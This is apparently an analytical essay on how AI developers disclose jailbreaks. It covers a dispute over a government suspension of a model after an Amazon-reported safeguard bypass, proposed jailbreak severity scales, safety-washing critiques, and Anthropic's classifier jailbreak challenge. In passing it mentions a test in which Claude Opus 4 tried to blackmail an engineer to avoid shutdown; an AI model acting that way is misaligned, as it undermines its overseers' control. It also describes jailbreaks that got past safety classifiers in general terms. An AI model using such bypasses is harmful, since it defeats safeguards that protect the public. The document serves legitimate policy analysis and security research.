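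Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks because it is a large cloud provider, and that it doesn't discuss the details. This implies, but doesn't state, that officials approached Amazon first. Nolan reported that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If that is right, the timing is little evidence of Amazon's motives, since officials would naturally ask about a model soon after its release. As a government supplier, Amazon would also have a strong reason to answer fully, because it would look very bad if officials later learned that it had known about a flaw and kept quiet.

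### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company ran these tests itself while its best product was off the market, so outside support for its claim matters.

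The security specialist Katie Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She argued that defenders need a model to find and fix flaws in code, and she denied that the technique was a bypass at all. Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that several other models could review code for flaws in a similar way. The signatories had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to keep a tool that helps defenders, but people who use such tools are also well placed to judge them.

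David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took the opposite view. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. The cyberweapon he meant was Mythos, and safeguards are the only difference between it and the public model.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks looked at what the bypassed safeguard was meant to protect. An official could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still worry that a safeguard that failed on an easy request might fail on a hard one. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had worked only on requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution.

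That answer is convincing for the vulnerabilities but less so for the exploit. In its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, Anthropic counts exploit development as a high-risk use. Amazon's researchers had obtained a demonstration of an exploit, so a safeguard had arguably failed, even if the failure did little harm.

Moussouris had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. She was right that a fix would have drawbacks. Anthropic's new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that many security practitioners have complained that Fable 5's classifiers interfere with legitimate work. But Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and that government testers, who tried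 both the old and the new safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### What is on the record

Sacks also claimed that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks made this claim under his own name, but he presented it as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand. On 12 June Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

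An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials thought they had explained enough and Anthropic did not. Everyone agrees that Anthropic left the model running until the order arrived. It is much less clear whether the company refused to repair the flaw, since it had a repair within three weeks.

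| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Anthropic, on the record |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests, with support from the open letter |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, on the record but second-hand |
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the flaw with officials | Press reports; Amazon won't discuss it |
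| At least five other companies called officials | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback | One unnamed source, in Politico |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, in Semafor; Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access |

Most of the evidence about why Amazon and the government acted as they did comes from anonymous sources. Kahn reported that one of them told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have inflamed the dispute. If so, both politics and the jailbreak influenced the decision. Sacks denied that the decision was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the government.

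### A scale for rating jailbreaks

On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and developers had none for which jailbreaks to fix first. The draft rates cyber jailbreaks by four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
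- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Developers may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a zero overall.

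Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero if Anthropic's tests are right, even though it was simple to use and easy to find, which would earn it high marks on at least two criteria. Anthropic was proposing this standard just after the jailbreak had caused it to lose its main product for nearly three weeks.

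The rule is still sensible, even though Anthropic may have arrived at it out of need. A jailbreak that gives people what they can already get elsewhere adds little danger. CNAS, which has no model to defend, also treats access to already available capabilities as low in severity.

### Who gains from a standard that companies write

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but described the company's proposal as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. The proposal's timing and audience fit that reading. Anthropic published it on the day the controls ended, linked its commitments to the June executive order, and asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Several of the commitments extended what Anthropic already did, such as letting the government test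 models before release.

Some of its promises would be easier for large developers to keep than for small ones. Anthropic said it would set up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A company with thirty employees could hardly match that.

The comparison with existing tools also creates an odd incentive, because developers can rate jailbreaks of their own models as harmless by pointing to a popular, equally capable model with weak safeguards. FAR.AI argued in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on the least secure leading models available. Under the draft scale, those models would also lower the scores given to jailbreaks of other models.

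But the same comparison most disadvantages the company with the most capable model, because a jailbreak of that model unlocks abilities no other tool can match. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. A jailbreak that exposed those abilities in Fable 5 would have a high capability gain, while the same jailbreak in a competitor's weaker model might have none. A company writing a standard purely for its own benefit would have avoided this comparison.

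A more general problem is that developers would rate jailbreaks in their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale but warn that developers have an incentive to understate severity. Capability gain is the easiest score to understate, because the developer chooses which other models to test and how much effort to put into testing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

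CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and rate the danger. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but it adds "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when a model carries out long tasks by itself. Government graders would have no sales to protect, but they might have political reasons to be harder on one company than another. The supply chain dispute shows why Anthropic might worry about that.

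The best argument for letting companies write the first draft of a jailbreak severity scale is that one was needed quickly. Officials had just restricted a widely used model without any published test of how dangerous a jailbreak must be to justify a restriction. The developers knew the technical details, and Anthropic published the draft and invited criticism. Software security already has a common severity score, which lets companies and governments discuss a flaw in the same terms even when they disagree about what to do. A public scale also makes self-serving scores easier to spot, because outsiders can apply the same criteria and compare results.

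*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's scale uses much the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three, and groups them into severity and likelihood. Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but nobody has confirmed how much of the text it contributed. OpenAI is also a member, though Anthropic had not named it as a partner on its draft.

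The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that developers may ignore it. It is still collecting comments on the scale and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Anthropic's idea is now an industry proposal, but it doesn't bind anyone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public. The usual worry is that fixed costs are harder for small companies to bear. If a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half.

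Nolan noted that Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by fear-mongering about AI. Sacks made the best-known accusation on X in October 2025, in reply to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears about the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation the following month. After Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign, LeCun replied that people were spreading alarm with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

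Sacks was attacking Clark's essay, which was about AI as a whole, and LeCun was attacking the espionage report. The report comes closer to a jailbreak publication, because the hackers had tricked Claude into helping them, but it was about the whole campaign, in which the trick was one step. Applying the charge to jailbreak publications would take a further argument, which neither man made in those posts.

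Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported and that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply to the worry about start-ups, but it doesn't answer LeCun, because a large company that gives its models away would still have to comply. LeCun worked for such a company, so he wasn't neutral either.

Anthropic's lobbying on another bill is harder to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A company seeking laws that served its own interests would normally welcome protection from lawsuits. A cynic could answer that Anthropic expects liability to hurt its less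 careful competitors more, but by that reasoning almost any position on the bill would be evidence of capture.

By June 2026 Sacks was making nearly the opposite accusation. He said Anthropic had put keeping its consumer model online ahead of safety, even though it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Both accusations could be true, because a company can exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and play down a flaw in its own product. Someone who believed both would expect Anthropic's jailbreak reports to be alarming about other companies' models and reassuring about its own.

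The many-shot post doesn't fit this, because it did little to reassure readers about Claude. Microsoft's February 2026 report on open-weight models doesn't fit either, because it was restrained, even though its subject was the one best suited to a campaign against such models. The Fable 5 accounts fit better, since Anthropic spent much of them explaining why the jailbreak was minor, but it would have had to say the same if the jailbreak really was minor.

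### What publishing a jailbreak costs now

Before June 2026 a developer that published a jailbreak risked embarrassment and some misuse. Now it may also lose the model for a time. Suppose that the government suspends a model with probability p if its developer publishes a jailbreak. If the developer stays silent, an outsider may still find the jailbreak and report it, with probability r, and the government then suspends the model with probability s. Looking only at this risk, the developer should publish when

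p < r × s.

There is some reason to think s is larger than p. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. A developer that announces a flaw along with a fix looks more serious than one that officials have to call. Suppose p is 5 per cent and s is 20 per cent. If outsiders have an even chance of finding the jailbreak, silence carries a 10 per cent risk of suspension, compared with 5 per cent for publication. If they have only a one in ten chance, the risk from silence falls to 2 per cent, and silence is the better choice.

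The threat of suspension thus encourages developers to disclose jailbreaks that others will soon find and to hide those that nobody else is likely to find. Public safety requires roughly the same approach to disclosing the methods themselves. But the threat also leads companies to hide that a hard-to-find jailbreak exists, which customers and governments would want to know.

A developer can also tell officials about jailbreaks privately, which may now be the most attractive choice. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them. Officials would then be informed, but the public would still depend on what the company later chose to release. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open even with the government,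 Nolan reported.

The new risk is greater for some models than others. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the US government imposed no such controls on that model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. If officials keep that position, a developer can still publish jailbreaks of older or weaker models with little political risk. It has the most reason to hesitate before publishing jailbreaks of its best model, where an undisclosed jailbreak would matter most.

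Outsiders have also held back from publishing jailbreaks. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for posting jailbreaks online, claimed soon after Fable 5's launch that he had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). In July 2026, after the suspension, he claimed to have a jailbreak but withheld it. The change fits the idea that publishing had become riskier, but Pliny had no product for the government to suspend. He might have feared legal trouble, misuse or another shutdown that would deprive everyone of a model. Others can't check that the jailbreak works while he withholds it.

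Among developers, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and introduced them in stages. Techzine thought the Fable 5 affair had frightened the company, which is plausible but only an inference from the timing. Anthropic became more open about its cyber safeguards, publishing a detailed list of what Fable 5 should refuse and starting a programme for cyber jailbreaks. But both of its June accounts dealt with a jailbreak the government already knew about, so they don't show that Anthropic would still voluntarily disclose a serious one unknown to officials. OpenAI's September disclosures of misalignment were closer to that kind of disclosure, though they didn't concern jailbreaks by users.

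## The critics' case: reputation management and safety-washing

Critics of AI developers could say that Anthropic's accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak follow a typical pattern, in which a company admits what others have found or soon will, and chooses its other admissions carefully. The strongest version of their case is that a developer reports failures that do it little harm, describes the danger in ways that make its model sound powerful, and gets credit for being open when it should have to earn that credit by making its models safer. Even if every sentence in its reports is true, readers may still think better of the company than it deserves.

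Critics charge that AI developers disclose selectively, that their talk of danger advertises their models' capability, and that they publish research papers instead of acting more safely. A company could be guilty of any one of these without the others. Several of the critics were discussing something other than jailbreak reports, so their arguments don't always apply to those reports as fully as they seem to.

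### What safety-washing means

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which people used loosely for years before economists tried to define it. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) noted that even a book on the subject never defined the word. They quoted a dictionary that called it disinformation, but disagreed because the companies in their examples mostly told the truth and left part of it out. For instance, the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where state law set the strictest standards in the industry.

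Lyon and Maxwell defined greenwash as disclosing good information about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad, to create an overly favourable image. Campaigners have extended the idea to other subjects. In 2000 Ralph Nader accused companies of "bluewashing" themselves by signing up to a United Nations compact. The term "safety-washing" applies the same idea to AI.

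*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) uses the word differently, to mean presenting gains in a model's general capability as progress on safety. A more capable model may do better on a safety test because it does better on most tests, and a company that announces the higher score as a safety advance is safety-washing. This criticism hardly applies to jailbreak publications, because they report that a model failed a safety test and don't claim progress.

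Critics of these publications use "safety-washing" to mean creating an undeserved image of safety or responsibility. The term depends on whether the image is accurate, not on why the company created it. A developer could publish a jailbreak purely for the sake of its image without safety-washing, if it deserves that image. A sincere warning from researchers can also be safety-washing if it helps a careless employer look careful.

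### Choosing which failures to admit

Selective disclosure doesn't work on readers who know what the company has tested. Suppose readers know that a developer tested two safeguards, and it publishes a good result for only one. They will assume that the other failed, since the developer would have published a second success. Lyon and Maxwell cite earlier economic work showing that a sceptical audience can force a company to disclose everything in this way, as long as disclosure costs nothing. The argument doesn't hold when the audience can't tell whether the company has the information.

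A hypothetical example shows what a company gains by hiding failures. Suppose half of 100 safeguards are sound, and developers have tested half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. They publish the 25 successes and hide the 25 failures. Of the 75 safeguards with no published result, 25 are sound, so a sensible reader gives each a one in three chance of being sound. If a developer with one good result and one bad one publishes both, readers credit it with one sound safeguard. If it publishes only the good one, they credit it with one and a third on average.

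An honest developer suffers in this example even though nobody lies or reasons badly. If it publishes one good result and has never tested its other safeguard, readers think that safeguard has a one in three chance of a good result, when the true figure is one in two.

A company gains less from hiding bad results as readers become surer that it has tested its safeguards. If developers test 90 per cent of their safeguards, a safeguard with no published result has only about a 9 per cent chance of being sound. Lyon and Maxwell similarly concluded that environmental management systems, which keep a firm informed about its own record, discourage greenwash by firms that people already expect to perform badly.

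This theory is hard to apply to jailbreaks because a published jailbreak is bad news, which a company following the example would keep quiet. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study of 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, supplies the missing step. It starts from the observation that some firms under pressure to report their environmental damage disclose the relatively benign parts, so that they look transparent while hiding how they really perform.

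A developer could protect its reputation by choosing which jailbreaks to publish. Suppose it knows of one that works on every company's models, which it can partly block, and another that works only on its own model, which it can't block at all. Publishing the shared one would do little harm to its standing relative to competitors. Readers may also conclude that a company so frank about one flaw would have told them about a worse one. Admitting a failure therefore doesn't answer the charge of selective disclosure unless the failure is about as bad as the ones the company withheld.

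This is a good theory of how selective disclosure could work, but the study covers pollution between 2004 and 2007 and can't show that any AI developer has behaved this way. Showing that would require some knowledge of what the developer withheld.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an activist may audit the firm and punish it for hiding bad news. The outsiders who find jailbreaks are best placed to audit a developer's account of them, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty agreements stop many of these outsiders from speaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements "protect lab reputations more than the public". They were writing about the terms imposed on outsiders, not developers' own reports, and they applauded both companies for inviting outside testing. But their complaint strengthens the charge of selective disclosure, because a company that controls what outsiders may reveal has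 less reason to fear exposure.

The critics have interests of their own. Barton-Cooper has looked for jailbreaks himself and would like finders to have more freedom to publish. Gleave's proposals would create more work for independent testers such as FAR.AI. But the terms of the agreements are public, and they are equally restrictive whatever the critics' interests.

Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, raised a related doubt about the tests that companies choose. IT Brief UK quoted him as saying that attackers adapt and don't often rely on set prompts or familiar jailbreaks from public collections. If he is right, a developer could report excellent results against well-known jailbreaks and be much less safe than those results suggest. He was promoting a service that Mindgard presented as a way to move from vendors' claims to independent analysis, so he profits when customers distrust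 what developers publish about themselves. His point about attackers is still plausible, and it also applies to FAR.AI's test of publicly known techniques.

Critics who press for more honest jailbreak reports could end up with fewer reports. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, more pressure reduces greenwash but also leads some firms to disclose less, and firms with good records may stop disclosing altogether. Lyon and Maxwell point out that activists denounced BP, which often talked about its efforts against global warming, while Exxon, which had been vocally sceptical about climate change for years, attracted less attention.

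### Why confession can be good for a reputation

The charge of selective disclosure assumes that admitting a flaw can help a company. Psychologists have tested this in experiments on "stealing thunder", or revealing your own bad news before somebody else does. The tactic comes from the courtroom, where a defendant may do better by mentioning damaging evidence before the prosecution does.

Fennis and Stroebe (2014), in *Softening the blow*, gave 65 Dutch students a newspaper article about an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. Some read that the company had called a press conference to announce the problem, and the others read that an outside agency had exposed it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. It was ordered by 59 per cent of those who read that the company had announced the problem itself (20 of 34), compared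 with 13 per cent of the others (4 of 31).

The difference is striking, but the sample was small, the company was fictional and the side effect was mild. Two further experiments by Fennis and Stroebe narrowed the finding. One concerned a chemical spill in the Rhine and the other an insurer that had wrongly rejected claims. In both, companies that broke the news themselves kept more trust than those exposed by others, but only if they had a poor reputation.

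If this carries over to AI, Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, may gain less from confessing than a developer that people already distrust. But in an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) found that people still trusted organisations with a good reputation more than those with a bad one after a confession. Confession also worked better than exposure when the crisis was a harmful product, which is closer to a jailbreak than a moral scandal is.

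Explaining the confession may help further. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told Canadian students about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In one version he announced it himself, and in another he also gave his reasons for doing so, such as not wanting to break the public's trust. Across this and five other experiments, people found the wrongdoer more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert, when he explained either why he was confessing or how he had discovered the problem. This held even when he had done nothing to repair the damage.

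If a reader trusted Anthropic's many-shot post more because it gave reasons for publishing, that reader reacted as these participants did, whether or not Anthropic intended that effect. But the experiments were about politicians and doctors who had done something wrong. A company that finds a flaw through its own research has less to confess, and might gain more or less than they did from explaining itself.

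All this research compares confessing a flaw with being exposed by someone else, not with successfully keeping the flaw secret, which would presumably be better for a company's image than either. A company that cares only about its reputation should therefore confess when it expects somebody else to reveal the flaw, and otherwise keep quiet. Anthropic expected others to discover many-shot jailbreaking soon, which would have been a reason to confess for the sake of appearances as well as a reason to warn people, so that expectation isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

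*Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that the tactic's benefit disappeared when people knew the organisation was trying to persuade them. If the same is true of jailbreak reports, critics who call a report public relations make it less effective as public relations, at least among readers who believe them.

### Danger as an advertisement

LeiTech, a Chinese technology news outlet, makes the most direct argument that seeming dangerous helps sell an AI model. It complains that in AI "perceived danger has become proof of capability". Its main example is a test that Anthropic published around the launch of Claude Opus 4, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The story drew far more attention than a better benchmark score would have, and LeiTech infers that Anthropic meant it to support the launch.

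LeiTech finds the same pattern at OpenAI. The o1 model received a medium risk rating in September 2024, and GPT-5 received a high one in August 2025. LeiTech compares the rising ratings to version numbers. OpenAI also reported that its testers spent over 1,000 hours labelling risky conversations about biology for the system that monitors o3 and o4-mini. LeiTech reads this as a boast that the models were advanced enough to need so much work.

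Customers can't easily measure how capable a model is, so they may look for other evidence. Danger is good evidence of capability when the same ability can help or harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a company that wants to fix its software. A developer that describes the threat in detail may therefore impress customers while seeming to warn them.

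But the evidence that companies do this on purpose is thin. Risk ratings would also rise if models were really becoming more dangerous. Developers have a good reason to publish safety reports at launch, because that is when people start using the model and need to know its risks. LeiTech is also careless with facts, at one point attributing Adobe's image generator, Firefly, to Google DeepMind. Like any news outlet, it has an interest in a story about calculating companies.

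LeiTech wrote mainly about the safety documents that accompany new models and about tests of model behavior. It mentions jailbreaks once, saying that Anthropic published data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showing that the model kept refusing under extreme prompts, and that analysts on X accused the company of selling safety as a product feature. Anthropic was reporting a success, so the accusation, if fair, supports the charge of selective disclosure rather than the idea that danger sells.

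The argument that developers publicize danger to make their models look powerful doesn't fit jailbreak publications well. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard is weak, not that the model behind it is powerful. If the same jailbreak works on every leading model, it doesn't make any one of them look especially capable. Anthropic also said in its post on many-shot jailbreaking that it did not think current models posed catastrophic risks, which would be an odd thing to say if it were trying to impress customers with how dangerous its models were.

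In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic stressed that weaker models could do the same things the jailbreak had unlocked. A developer that wanted to advertise danger could have let readers believe that those capabilities were extraordinary. But Anthropic was trying to get Fable 5 back on the market, so it had an unusually strong reason to play the danger down. The episode shows only that a stronger incentive can outweigh the incentive to look dangerous.

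Sacks and LeCun also accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI, but they thought it was trying to influence regulation, not to attract customers.

### Papers in place of safer conduct

The broadest charge is that developers publish research because it is cheaper than changing what they do. To use invented numbers, a company might earn much the same goodwill from a $1 million paper as from a product delay that costs $50 million. If the public can't tell which does more for safety, a company interested only in goodwill will choose the paper. The argument depends only on a large difference in cost and a public that has trouble judging the results.

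Lyon and Maxwell describe a case of this kind among American electric utilities. Those that joined a voluntary government programme reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003, but their emissions rose, while utilities outside the programme reduced theirs. The programme let companies report on individual projects, so they could describe the successful ones and leave out their total emissions. The reports were legal, but they would have misled a reader trying to find out which utilities were polluting less.

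LeiTech makes a similar complaint about AI. It compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a popular speed test for smartphones. Some manufacturers designed their phones to run at full power when they detected the test, so the scores rose faster than the phones improved. LeiTech thinks the same thing is happening with safety reports, and says OpenAI's reports grow longer while its real investment in safety becomes "increasingly hollow". LeiTech gives no figures for that investment. It also wants companies to focus more on everyday harms such as voice-cloning scams. That is reasonable, but a company might neglect those harms and still take jailbreaks seriously.

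In *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, Landymore reports research from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which found that leading chatbots were still extremely vulnerable to jailbreaks and that easy techniques still worked months after their discovery. The companies "don't care", according to his headline. If developers publish jailbreaks but don't fix known ones, their papers look much more like a substitute for action. But Landymore criticizes how companies respond to jailbreaks found by others, not what they publish about their own.

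FAR.AI's results from July 2026 suggest that he was too quick to group the companies together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that held out. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore done a good deal about known jailbreaks, at least in these models. The complaint fits Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro much better.

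Anthropic and OpenAI have both published jailbreaks and did best in the test. If publication took the place of safer conduct, one might expect the companies that publish most about jailbreaks to have poor safeguards. Other grades show a smaller gap between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. A C+ meant testing of uneven quality with little input from outsiders.

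These comparisons are weak evidence against the idea that publication replaces work on safeguards. They cover only a few companies, and a rich company that cares about safety may both publish more and build better safeguards, without either causing the other. They also don't show whether publication replaces other kinds of caution. LeiTech notes the criticism that Anthropic talks about safety while expanding its models' abilities as aggressively as its competitors do. Better classifiers don't address that criticism, because it is about what the company is building.

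### How companies respond to other people's jailbreaks

A company's response to a jailbreak found by an outsider may reveal more about how it treats bad news than its report of one it found itself, because it has more control over how its own finding is presented.

When a journalist asked the four companies in FAR.AI's test for comment in July 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the findings "reflect the sustained investment we've made in our safeguards". Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said they "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others.

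Both remarks are reasonable, but only the company with the bad result stressed the test's limits. Shah's objection applies equally to the good results, because a test that can't fully assess Gemini can't fully assess Claude either. FAR.AI's cost estimate is also weak evidence about attackers willing to spend more than $14,000. Aciman didn't claim that Claude was unbreakable, and added that Anthropic keeps changing its safeguards as attacks improve. Still, this was a small example of the selective emphasis expected from a press office.

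OpenAI did not respond, although it had done as well as Anthropic. A company that took every chance to improve its image would have welcomed the good publicity. SpaceXAI, whose Grok model had done worst, did not respond either. Since one company had a good result and the other a bad one, their silence is weak evidence of what either wanted.

Complaints about individual jailbreaks are more troubling. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, has uneven experiences. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for improving safeguards and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper sent xAI redacted evidence that its model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and the importance of the jailbreak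 that Amazon reported.

A company that disputes a finding may be protecting its image, or it may be right. Many security professionals thought Anthropic was right when it disputed Amazon's jailbreak finding. Whoever finds a jailbreak also has a reason to overstate its severity, since a severe one brings more credit and, under a bounty, more money. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company would still rate a jailbreak as minor if its own researchers had found it and wanted to publish.

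### What the replies answer

A natural defence is that reports of failure embarrass the companies that publish them. In November 2025, Anthropic, Oxford University and Stanford University released a joint study of jailbreaks in models that reason before they answer. Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reported in Fortune that advanced models might be easier to hack than people had thought, raising concerns about models already used by businesses and consumers. Anthropic sells to those customers, and it is hard to see how this coverage made its models look more capable. The study is therefore good evidence against the charge that such reports advertise danger.

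It is a weaker answer to the charge of selective disclosure. It rebuts the crude claim that companies publish only good news, but not the claim that they publish the mildest bad news. The embarrassment also fell on the whole industry. Fortune's headline was about reasoning models in general, and a customer worried about Claude would have had the same reason to worry about its competitors.

Another defence is that silence would have been easier. No law required Anthropic to publish its work on many-shot jailbreaking, and a company that worried only about its image could have briefed its competitors without publishing. This defence is strong when a flaw is likely to stay hidden, but much weaker when others will soon find it, because the experiments on confession suggest that a company then does better to speak first. Silence may also draw more criticism than it used to. LeiTech says that when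 Meta released Llama 4 without a safety report, commentators asked whether it was reluctant to disclose the risks. If people expect safety reports from every large developer, publishing one shows less about the company than it did before.

Defenders can also say that a company does nothing wrong by earning a good reputation through useful work. Meta could use Anthropic's warning whatever Anthropic's managers hoped to gain from it. This is the best reply to anyone who treats self-interest as proof of safety-washing, because a company that deserves its good reputation isn't misleading anybody. It also greatly weakens the complaint about advertising, because if a danger is real and the developer describes it accurately, customers are right to conclude that the model is powerful.

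If a company publishes one jailbreak but hides a worse one, the reputation it earns rests on an incomplete record. Critics also charge that developers publish papers instead of acting more safely. Showing that a report was embarrassing, voluntary and useful doesn't answer this charge, because publishing it can still cost far less than delaying a model or limiting what it can do. The developer has to show what it did about the danger.

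## What developers publish about themselves, about competitors, and what they hold back

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of failures in Claude, while Google DeepMind has reportedly blocked papers about flaws in OpenAI's models as well as papers that made its own Gemini models look bad. This record doesn't fit well with a desire to warn people, which should lead a developer to report its own failures as readily as its competitors', or with a concern mainly for image, which should make it much quicker to report its competitors'.

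### Anthropic's challenge to its own classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic publicly challenged people to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by new safety classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Two days into the week-long challenge, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

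The classifiers held for five days, and four entrants passed all eight questions in the last two days. Anthropic ruled that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another's jailbreak borderline, because the entrant had to feed the model parts of an answer, and ruled that the other two entrants' jailbreaks weren't universal. It paid $55,000 in total, including $25,000 to the two entrants who had won neither prize.

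Anthropic reported 339 participants, who together had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. But its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out everyone who failed there. Four successes out of 339 is 1.2 per cent. The rate among everyone who tried would be lower, which would have been better publicity for Anthropic.

Anthropic also published details of what went wrong. It described the most successful strategies in one line each and reported how many people had passed each question. It admitted that its grader had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Correcting the grader's errors would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. Anthropic argued, fairly, that real attackers would have a harder time because they would get no instant feedback from a grader and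 the company could update its classifiers during an attack. These points also make the failure look less serious.

Anthropic had promised in advance to announce any successful jailbreaks, so it couldn't hide a bad result, and the winners could have made it public anyway. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the aim as testing and validating the classifiers. This suggests that Anthropic hoped they would hold up, but it took a real risk that they wouldn't.

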